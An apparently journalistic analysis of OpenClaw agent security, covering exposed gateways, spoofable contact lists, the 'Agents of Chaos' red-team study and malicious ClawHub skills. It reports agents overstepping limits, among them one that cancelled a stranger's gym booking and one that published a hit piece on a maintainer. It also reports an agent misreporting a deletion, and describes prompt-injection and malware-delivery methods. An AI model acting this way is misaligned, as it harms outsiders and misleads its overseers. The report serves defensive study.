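Other totals came from people who queried existing search engines. For CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a security blogger searched Censys for gateways on four ports and published the query. Claw Times, reposting a VentureBeat interview, reports a live Censys search by Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks. Cyera gave results from two more search engines, Shodan and ZoomEye, without the queries it used. The highest total comes from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security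 Exposure Watchboard*, a public list that also promotes a commercial hosting service.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 January | almost 1,000 | Instances seen since the new year in a slow general scan | Cruz |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Panels with either of the two older names | Censys |
| 27 January–8 February | over 30,000 | Different instances seen in daily scans of one port | Cruz |
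| about 9 February | 40,214 | Instances on 28,663 internet addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February | over 135,000 | A later total from the same research | The Register |
| March | almost 500,000 | A live Censys search | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances on four ports, seen within about a day | CyberDesserts |
| May | over 65,000 | Shodan results | Cyera |
| May | over 180,000 | ZoomEye results | Cyera |
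| June | 605,904 | Entries on a public watchboard | fanweixiao |

The late-January surge was real. Censys saw the total rise from around 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, and Cruz's daily scans, which used the same method each time, recorded a 177% rise between 27 and 28 January. Google searches for "clawdbot" had peaked the day before that rise appeared. But the "almost 1,000" was an undercount, because Bitsight's general scan covers hundreds of ports and takes a long time to cover the whole internet.

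Some articles combine SecurityScorecard's figures into "135,000 instances in 82 countries", but the two numbers seem to come from different counts. HEAL Security connects the 82 countries with 42,900 unique internet addresses. One address can account for several instances, because a server can run several gateways or answer on several ports. SecurityScorecard's early figures showed about 1.4 instances per address. If the 135,000 instances were on roughly 42,900 addresses, the average would have been more than three per address, so there may have been far fewer separate machines than the headline suggested.

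The rise from 40,000 to 135,000 within days is also hard to interpret. SecurityScorecard attributed the continuing growth to new users, but it had found the first 40,000 in only 24 hours of scanning, so some of the increase probably came from existing machines that the scan had not yet found.

The figure of 245,000 for May is the sum of Cyera's two results, from Shodan and ZoomEye. Both search the same internet, so many machines probably appear in both results. If ZoomEye had found everything that Shodan did, the combined total would be just over 180,000. The sum would be right only if the two results had no machines in common, which is very unlikely.

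The widest disagreement was between two Censys searches, probably run within about a week of each other. Maor's found almost eight times as many instances as CyberDesserts'. The difference presumably lies in the queries, but only CyberDesserts published its query. The gap also casts doubt on CyberDesserts' main conclusion, that exposure had fallen by about 53% since February, because it compared its own Censys count with SecurityScorecard's figure of 135,000. Maor, meanwhile, reported that his total had roughly doubled in a week. The methods differ too much to show whether exposure was rising or falling in March.

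### Exposed, but to what?

A gateway exposed to the internet may still require authentication. Censys found that most of the instances it saw required a token. O'Reilly's sample from January, when the gateway's rules were looser, was similar. According to HackingPassion, he found more than 1,800 control panels on Shodan, of which eight were completely open and 47 had working logins. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), a blog post, quotes him telling The Register that the rest had "varying levels of protection". That isn't reassuring, but it does mean that most of the panels were not completely open.

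SecurityScorecard's estimates of how many instances were vulnerable are less clear. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine, and put the vulnerable share at 63% of deployments. But 12,812 is 32% of the 40,214 instances, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard's own page gives 35.4%, which matches HEAL Security's figures of 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses. Roughly a third is therefore more believable. These instances were not all equally easy to attack, since one flaw in SecurityScorecard's report, CVE-2026-25253, can be exploited only if the operator visits a malicious page.

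Some exposed gateways were decoys rather than real installations. Fogel and Cohen set up one that imitated a gateway and recorded who tried to break in. The first probes arrived within minutes, and some visitors ignored the AI model and tried the gateway's own commands, which they evidently knew from reading the source code. A scanner could easily count such a decoy as a real installation. Decoys are probably a small part of the total, but nobody has published a figure.

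The share of users who exposed their gateways is also unknown, because the total number of users is unknown. If 40,000 instances were exposed, that would be 20% of 200,000 users but 1% of four million. Scans can't show how many users there are, because they don't detect gateways on loopback, on private networks or behind most home routers. They mainly find rented servers. For example, about half of CyberDesserts' 63,070 instances were on the cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

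Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the number of reachable targets, not their share of all installations. In the invented example, an automated attack paid for itself at 250 reachable targets. O'Reilly's eight open panels would have been too few, but 12,812 vulnerable instances would have been plenty, even if most were hard to enter. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found nearly 10,000 internet addresses probing the gateway's usual port. The monitoring company GreyNoise had classed about a third of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

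An operator who closes the port disappears from the scans, but her agent keeps the same access to her computer. The counts also leave out everyone who had always stayed on loopback, although a malicious website could have reached some of them through their own browsers. The number at risk from those attacks depended on how many people still ran an old version, which no internet scan could measure.

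## Who counts as the trusted operator?

Blocking access to the gateway from the internet keeps strangers from logging in, but it doesn't stop them from writing to the agent. A personal assistant's job includes handling messages from relatives, colleagues and anyone else who has the operator's email address. OpenClaw's original threat model assumed that a single well-meaning operator gave all the instructions. That assumption fails when other people can also give instructions, or when a well-meaning operator loses control of the agent. It also doesn't account for outsiders whom the agent might harm.

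### Everyone who can message the agent shares its powers

Suppose the mother in the earlier example lets her assistant answer questions in the class parents' WhatsApp group, such as when the museum trip is. The assistant has the same access to her email and laptop there as it does in her private chats. According to OpenClaw's current security documentation, everyone who can message an agent with tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority". Another parent could ask it what else is in her calendar, or tell it to open a file. Unless she has restricted the assistant's tools for that group, only the model's judgement would prevent it from complying.

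Office software usually records what each person may do and checks every request against that record. OpenClaw mainly checks whether a sender may talk to the agent, and the tools then run with the operator's access, whoever made the request. This is simple and works well for one person. But when a group can message the agent, an attacker in that group may need no technical skill. According to the documentation, in most failures "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

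People outside the chat can influence the agent through what it reads, sometimes in ways that are hard to notice. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in which OpenClaw copied details of a Slack channel into the agent's basic instructions, so anyone who could edit those details could try to add instructions. Similar flaws let in text from error logs and from file and folder names.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, point out that how dangerous the agent is depends on whether several people share an installation, which channels lead to it and which accounts it can open. On a shared installation, one user can attack another indirectly by planting text in the agent's stored history, which the agent later reads while working for the other user.

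### Names that anyone could take

An operator can limit who talks to the agent by keeping a list of permitted contacts. On several messaging services, however, OpenClaw checked names that people could change against that list. Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake described in 13 *security advisories*, the formal notices of vulnerabilities that researchers file with a project.

Nextcloud Talk, for example, gives each account a permanent ID and a display name that its owner can change at any time. If an operator put "alice" on the list, OpenClaw accepted both the account with that ID and any account with that display name. Another Nextcloud Talk user could therefore get in by changing their display name to "alice".

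Telegram gives each account a permanent number, and people can also choose a username. If Alice gave up her username, whoever registered it next would inherit her access to the agent. OpenClaw's automated tests had confirmed that matching by username worked, because the developers regarded it as a feature. After the fix, the same test confirms that OpenClaw blocks a message whose sender matches only by username. The maintainers also wrote a repair tool that looks up the permanent number for each username on an operator's list. Without this tool, the fix would have locked out people the operator wanted to admit.

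Matching by name is convenient and does little harm in a chat where everyone knows each other. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the repeated flaw on developers writing the connections to 15 messaging services separately, with no shared routine for checking identity. Many of the fixes only removed code, so the safe version would have been no harder to write.

Some connections also failed to check that a message had come from the messaging service, which could let an outsider forge one. Ten advisories describe this problem. One such gap was an option for the phone and text service Twilio that the documentation called "less secure".

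### Twenty researchers and six agents

Even if the gateway correctly identifies an account, the model still has to work out whose wishes to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in February with six OpenClaw agents, four using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine, had an email account, and talked to its owner and others on Discord. All six could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, mostly by talking to them.

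The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher accused an agent called Ash of breaching privacy, claimed that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the text of nine unrelated messages. Another agent, Jarvis, had a mailbox containing made-up personal details. It refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but disclosed it, along with a bank account number, when the researcher asked for the whole email.

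A researcher also impersonated Ash's owner by taking his display name on Discord. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the researcher's user ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private conversation under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion and accepted orders to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access. The advisories describe the same confusion of names with identities, but here the model made the mistake, so correcting the list of permitted contacts would not have fixed it.

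In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to the document in memory. The researcher could still edit the web page that held the document, and later added rules disguised as holidays. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

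Other attacks failed. The agents did not obey fake administrator commands or instructions hidden in a picture, and one refused to forge the sender's address on an email. When a researcher asked the two Claude agents to move a file, one complied. The other refused and then warned the first that the request looked like manipulation.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen and did not try to estimate how often they would. They left some failed attempts out of the paper. They also used different attacks on different agents, so the results don't show whether Claude or Kimi was safer.

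### Steinberger's objection

Steinberger thought the paper misrepresented his software. In OpenClaw's account of its security work, he complained that the researchers had run it "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails" (sudo gives commands administrator rights), with broad shell access and no sandbox, and then written as if this were the default setup. He wrote that people who share an agent with others they don't trust also share its tools, and that this "is the design, not a hidden auth bug".

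He acknowledged that the researchers had added a short note saying guardrails were disabled before he complained. In their revised version, Shapira and colleagues say that unrestricted shell access was not the default setting. They also acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of the agent's channels, and they describe the result as a "homebrewed" system for several agents and users. So the attacks on Discord don't show what would happen to a person who is the only user of a default installation.

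Steinberger's complaint about the sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default. In one respect the researchers' setup was safer than an ordinary installation, since the agents ran on isolated machines without access to anyone's personal files. Administrator rights didn't cause most of the failures either. An agent doesn't need them to disclose emails it can already read.

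Some failures didn't depend on a shared chat. A researcher made a mail server stop working by sending more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. In another case, a researcher emailed Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked the researcher, but not its owner, to confirm this, and then went ahead. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but it was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software.

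An agent that only summarises email for its operator would be less exposed than one that also answers it. But anyone who wants an assistant to handle routine correspondence has to let it write to other people and read their replies, even if she is its only operator.

The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. OpenClaw's maintainers also say that nothing should depend on the model's judgement, and the study gives good reasons for that rule. In the original paper, Shapira and colleagues concluded that agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". Steinberger advises operators to give each group of people who trust one another its own agent and passwords, and to turn on the sandbox. This would have prevented much of the damage, but operators can only follow his advice if they know about the problem.

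### When a hostile request reaches the agent

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five company versions more systematically, using the 205 cases mentioned earlier. The cases cover the stages of a conventional break-in, from exploring a network to stealing passwords and disrupting a business. Attempts to gather information succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. Attempts at later stages succeeded less often overall, but the rates varied widely between combinations of product and model.

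| Attack | Product | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining credentials | OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 29% |
| Obtaining credentials | QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% |
| Sending data out | OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% |
| Sending data out | OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 20% |
| Sending data out | QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% |
| Acquiring tools for an attack | OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% |
| Acquiring tools for an attack | OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 14% |
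| Acquiring tools for an attack | KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 57% |
| Acquiring tools for an attack | AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 71% |

The OpenClaw rows differ only in the model, but no other product in the table runs Claude Sonnet 4, the model QClaw uses. QClaw's high rates could therefore come from the model, from Tencent's changes to the software, or from both. The samples are also probably small, and 86% would fit six successes in seven tests.

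These rates mostly describe how the agent handles a hostile request that reaches it. They don't measure the chance that a stranger could attack a particular operator, because the login or the list of permitted contacts may block the stranger's request. The tests follow the stages of a break-in, so they also leave out much of what went wrong in the Discord study, such as an agent taking orders from an impostor or giving in to days of persuasion.

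Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models probably refuse more of these requests, but neither study can show how many more. Wang and colleagues warn that a more capable model is not automatically safer. If a request looks like ordinary troubleshooting, such a model may just carry it out more effectively.

### When a well-meaning operator loses control

An agent can also go wrong when everyone who talks to it means well. Shapira and colleagues told one of their agents to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers first asked it to track its replies, then limited it to unread mail. They needed several days of such corrections to make the simple instruction work.

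The agents were also poor at recognising when a task was finished. When asked to update a file and watch it for changes, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and said the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. These requests came from someone other than the owner, but an owner could have made them just as innocently and not known the agents were still running until the bill arrived.

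In February 2026, AFP reported that Jack Luo, a computer science student, had told his AI agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible matches. He had not told it to do this, and he said the profile did not reflect who he really was.

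Summer Yue had given her agent a specific instruction, but the program lost it and the agent deleted her email. Luo's instruction was so broad that it arguably covered joining a dating site. A sandbox would not have helped him, because signing up for a website is an ordinary use of the internet access he had given the agent. He could have required the agent to ask before creating an account in his name, but only if he had thought of that beforehand.

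AFP also found that a popular MoltMatch profile used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. Unlike Luo, who could delete his profile and switch off his agent, she had no agent to control.

### Harm to people who never chose the agent

Jin and colleagues distinguish threats *to* an agent from threats *through* it. OpenClaw's security documents mostly deal with threats to the agent, such as a stranger trying to take it over. But an agent that works exactly as its operator set it up can still harm somebody else.

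In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man who had asked OpenClaw to book him into popular gym classes. Men's Fitness identified him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda. His agent found a weakness that let it book classes weeks further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Later, when he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked the agent if it was possible to move him to the top.

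The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," it told its user, according to the ABC report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). The cancellation had gone through, so the user was now third. He asked the agent to undo it, but it couldn't put the other customer back.

Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tested it on a real person. Australia's cyber security agency called this *specification gaming*, in which an AI system achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended, and noted that Bird had not explicitly approved the cancellation (ASD, 2026). The agency advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person approve the agents' actions, particularly when these might affect other users of a service.

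Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but the public account depends largely on Bird and on messages from his agent. Bird has since deleted his blog post about it and declined a BBC interview. Agents also sometimes report actions they haven't completed, as Ash did. Still, the story is plausible, because the booking system's flaw is a common kind of mistake and exploiting it would take little skill. According to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as two of the agents in the Discord study.

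If the account is accurate, the gym's software was also at fault. But most people in the class would never have looked for the flaw, and Bird hadn't asked his agent to look for it either. Websites with weak checks have long depended partly on customers who don't know how to abuse them or don't want to, but an agent may know how and not hold back.

The other well-documented case took place in February. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explained that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required a human who could show they understood any new code. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter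 of routine.

The agent responded with an angry blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it under the rejected code. He saw this as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the change. He had never installed OpenClaw or agreed to deal with this agent, and at first he did not know who was running it.

The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see if it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, to protect the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

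The operator denied starting the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The Decoder reports that his messages to the agent were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want", and that he told the agent to act more professionally after it mentioned negative feedback. A plain-English file described the personality he wanted the agent to have and used none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. He apologised to Shambaugh but did not explain why he had left the agent running for six days after the post.

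Outsiders can't verify the operator's claim that he didn't know about the post in advance. If the claim is true, he gave an agent a combative character and a place to publish, then largely ignored it. If it is false, he used the agent to attack Shambaugh, a volunteer, and then blamed the software. The harm to Shambaugh was the same either way, and the operator's anonymity made it hard to hold him accountable.

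He had also followed some of the best security advice available to an OpenClaw operator. His separate machine and accounts protected him well but did not protect Shambaugh. Good isolation may even make an operator less careful, because the agent can do him little damage. This is a gap in the case for leaving safety to operators, who have a stronger reason to protect their own files than a stranger's reputation or place in a gym class.

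### From one operator to a trusting team

By September, OpenClaw's documentation described a wider group of users than it had in February. The maintainers now support a gateway for either one operator or a "mutually trusting team". Version 2.0 had introduced shared sessions in August, which let a family or colleagues work with the same agent in one conversation.

| Question | February 2026 | September 2026 |
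|---|---|---|
| Who may share a gateway? | Nobody; one trusted operator each | One operator or a team whose members trust one another |
| Do people on it have different powers? | No; anyone who logs in counts as the operator | Named roles can limit what each teammate's connections do |
| What should separate customers do? | Use separate gateways | Use separate gateways, with a guide for companies that host them |
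| Can hostile users safely share one? | No | No |

In the new wording, the maintainers acknowledge that people share agents. The named roles are useful for tasks such as keeping a junior colleague from changing settings by accident, but the maintainers call them "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". (A tenant is one of several customers on the same system.) A company that sells OpenClaw to 50 clients therefore still needs 50 gateways. This rule is expensive but sensible, since the software was not built to keep hostile users apart.

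Agents on one gateway can now also read one another's sessions by default, including old conversations. If a team member sandboxes her own agent, it can't freely look through her colleagues' conversations, but their unsandboxed agents can still read hers. The maintainers do not count this default as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's security audit lists it as informational and warns only if it finds signs that people with different levels of trust are using the gateway.

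A team of well-meaning people may also be less safe than it seems, because an attacker could take over any member's account. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1% chance per year of losing an account to an attacker. In a team of 20, the chance of losing at least one account in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, if the risks are independent. The attacker might then be able to use the shared agent's tools and read other people's conversations. The documentation's test is whether teammates trust one another, but they also need to trust one another to choose strong passwords and avoid suspicious links.

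Families don't fit the definition neatly either. Parents may trust a teenager not to steal from them and still not want him to read their messages to a doctor. Families could use separate gateways, but that would defeat much of the purpose of a shared assistant, and many parents wouldn't know how to set them up.

The wider trust model also does little to protect outsiders such as Shambaugh or the gym customer. An agent that writes an insulting post or cancels a stranger's booking bypasses no login or sandbox and violates no gateway policy, so the harm need not involve a vulnerability in OpenClaw. The maintainers could not list every way an agent might harm somebody, but they could make it ask before it publishes under a person's name or changes another customer's booking, as the Australian agency's advice implies. OpenClaw has approval prompts for commands, but they are off by default. Even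 with them on, Bird might have seen only a technical request, and would have had to work out that approving it would take away somebody else's place.

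## Can extensions written by strangers be made safe to install?

An operator can keep strangers out of her agent's chats and still let them give it orders, because she may install skills they wrote.

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. The agent loads the full text into the model's context when the description seems useful for the task, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Most skills contain no code. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found scripts in 44% of ClawHub's skills around March, while Koc and colleagues found code files in 10% of a much larger set at the end of May.

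Suppose the mother in the earlier example writes her own skill, which tells the model to look for emails from the school each morning, put any dates in the calendar and send her a summary. The model can safely treat this text as an order from her because she wrote it. If a stranger had written the skill and added a line telling the model to copy each email to another address, that line would carry the same authority.

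An attacker can also split the harm between a skill's instructions and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files that tells the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. The script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. Read separately, the instructions describe a sensible backup step and the code performs an upload, as many honest skills do. The example comes from a public collection of prompt-injection skills, so somebody may have written it for research. But *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes real attackers using similar disguises, such as presenting password theft as setting up a login or the collection of private files as gathering context.

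According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub without proving who they were.

### A popular skill that nobody had checked

In late January, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who fixed the proxy flaw, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that people who used it saw a message saying he had harmlessly hacked them.

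The registry displayed each skill's download count but did not check whether one person was downloading the same skill repeatedly. O'Reilly used a simple script to push his skill's count above 4,000. According to the technology news site The Stack, developers in seven countries downloaded the skill before he ended the experiment.

Three Cisco researchers, Chang, Narajala and Habler, then ran the skill through a scanner they had built, which produced nine findings, two of them critical. The skill contained instructions for the agent to send data silently to the skill author's server and to ignore its safety guidelines while doing so. The researchers called the skill "functionally malware", which is fair because a criminal could have used the same instructions to steal something. However, they tested only one skill, which was already notorious, so the result doesn't show how common such skills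 are.

Download counts are still poor evidence that anyone has looked at a skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the median ClawHub listing had 515 downloads in June, yet 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Many of those downloads may have come from automated programs.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

On 1 February the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) wrote the report in the voice of an OpenClaw bot, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. He counted 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

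The attackers published skills that people were likely to want, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 17 skills for Google's email and calendar services. The professional-looking descriptions said that each skill needed another program to work. Windows users got this program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal.

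Anyone who followed these steps installed malware. The Mac version belonged to a family called Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The other six skills worked differently. Two hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of code for searching a betting market, and a supposed weather tool sent OpenClaw's stored credentials to an outside address.

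By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had raised its count of malicious ones to 824. The newly counted skills included fake security scanners. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes attackers registering as ClawHub developers and uploading malicious skills in bulk. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February Antiy had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to only twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later one, perhaps because it included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

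### From half the registry to one in 600

Later surveys produced very different percentages. The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious ones by their behaviour. *MalSkills* (2026) ran an automated detector on 150,108 skills from seven registries and then reviewed the 620 it flagged.

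| Sample | What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,857 ClawHub skills, about 1 February | Malicious, validated by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) | Koi |
| Over 10,700 ClawHub skills, 16 February | Malicious | 824 (under 7.8%) | Koi |
| 3,984 skills from two marketplaces | At least one critical security issue | 534 (13.4%) | Zhao and colleagues, citing Snyk |
| The same 3,984 skills | Confirmed malicious payload | 76 (1.9%) | Zhao and colleagues, citing Snyk |
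| ClawHub, around March | Flagged by the registry's own scanners | 46.8% | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 66,157 ClawHub skills, 20 April | Malicious after manual review | 627 (0.9%) | Zhao and colleagues |
| 67,453 ClawHub skills, 31 May | Malicious in the registry's automated verdict | 206 (0.3%) | Koc and colleagues |
| 98,380 skills from public registries | Malicious behaviour confirmed | 157 (0.16%) | *SKILLLITE*, citing Liu and colleagues |
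| 150,108 skills in seven registries | Malicious after manual review | 400 (0.27%) | *MalSkills* |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. In Snyk's sample, 1.9% of extensions had confirmed malicious payloads, 13.4% had critical issues, and 36.8% had security issues of any kind. The last figure includes honest authors' mistakes, such as storing a password carelessly.

A few prolific attackers can also greatly change the percentage. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the later figures. So the early 12% mostly reflected how much that campaign had uploaded to a small registry. Zhao and colleagues traced 88% of their 627 malicious skills to two accounts.

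The registry then grew more than twentyfold in four months. Most of the new skills were not malicious, and moderators removed many of the bad ones, so percentages from February soon went out of date. Some were doubtful from the start. *SKILLLITE* repeats Cisco's statement that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. That would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Koi found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

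The most reassuring figure comes from Holzbauer and colleagues, who checked whether flagged skills matched the GitHub projects they came from. After this check, only 15 of 2,887 combinations of skill and project (0.52%) still looked suspicious, which is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms. But the result may not hold for ClawHub, which hosts its skills itself, because many of them may have no GitHub project to compare against.

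The low percentages in the table are probably undercounts, since Zhao and colleagues and *MalSkills* manually reviewed only what their detectors had flagged. If 12% of skills were malicious, someone who installed ten at random would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. At 0.3%, the chance would be about 3%. People don't choose skills at random, though, and attackers try to influence their choices with familiar names and inflated download counts.

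### What the scanners look for

In February OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. As OpenClaw describes the process, ClawHub packs each new skill into one file, computes the file's fingerprint and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has no earlier analysis, ClawHub uploads the file. One of Google's language models then reads the whole skill and summarises what it does. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day, in case new evidence changes the verdict.

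On 1 June the project added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for problems such as hidden instructions and excessive access. ClawHub now scans skills before listing them. An AI reviewer, ClawScan, gives a final verdict based on the publisher's history and the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a search for dangerous code patterns. SkillSpector's warnings don't block a skill on their own. Each skill also gets a card showing who published it and what it can do.

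The three scanners "barely overlap at all", though OpenClaw had expected them to mostly agree. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% had a warning from only one. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. However, SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawScan judged suspicious. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners' different specialities, since VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in bundled files and SkillSpector is good at finding risky instructions.

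That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the combined verdict is right. ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it produces a verdict, and no human had checked most of its verdicts. Xiong and Zhang tested the scanners against human judgement. Two people reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scan results, and marked those that raised concerns serious enough to need human review. An AI-based scanner caught an estimated 61% of these, VirusTotal 25% and the search for code patterns 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers had concerns about 24%.

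The reviewers also marked problems less serious than malware, so these figures are not rates of missed malware. The skills came from a pool of only 276 whose files still matched an archive from March, so they may not represent the registry. Still, a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

### When the harmful part is a sentence

An antivirus engine compares files with known malware or looks for code that behaves like malware. An instruction such as "send a copy of each summary to this address" contains no malicious code for it to find, because the agent carries out the instruction with the ordinary email tool its operator gave it. OpenClaw acknowledged this limitation when it announced the VirusTotal partnership, which it called "not a silver bullet".

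In June, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. Two used plain instructions to make money. One of these presented itself as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and to recommend them using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list after installation, so a scan of the original skill could not show what the agent would recommend later.

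The other told agents to pool their operators' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token. According to Unit 42, the publisher would buy the token first at the lowest price and could then sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' purchases for real demand.

A scanner that uses a language model can read such instructions, but it can only estimate how another model will follow them. O'Reilly told The Stack that a skill file might look innocent and that "what actually matters is how the AI interprets those instructions". A scanner also has to distinguish skills by purpose, because the mother's skill reads private email and sends a summary elsewhere, as would a skill for spying on her. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the computer were slightly more common among skills with a clean verdict than among suspicious ones.

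The remaining three skills that Unit 42 found were more conventional, and ClawHub should have had a better chance of catching them. Two used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had described it. The third had malicious instructions at the top of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding to make the file too large for many scanners to check. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw removed them and banned their publishers.

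### The cost of false alarms

ClawHub could catch more bad skills by lowering the threshold for a warning, but it would then wrongly flag more skills from honest authors. OpenClaw reported in the spring that its team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month. About 460 of them, or roughly two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the automated system had wrongly marked as suspicious. That count leaves out any authors who were wrongly flagged but didn't appeal.

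False alarms are hard to avoid when most skills are harmless. Suppose that 200 out of 67,000 skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 180 malicious skills and about 3,340 harmless ones, so about 19 out of 20 warnings would be wrong.

Some warnings are hard to call right or wrong. Koc and colleagues mention a skill for controlling a Roku television device, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawScan marked it suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram and another route that its description did not make clear. The maintainer meant no harm, but an operator would want to know about those routes.

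At the end of May, 37.8% of ClawHub's skills had a suspicious verdict. A person who sees a warning on more than a third of the skills she looks at will probably start to ignore the warnings, including the few that matter. Handling appeals also leaves the moderators less time for real attacks.

### Checks on publishers

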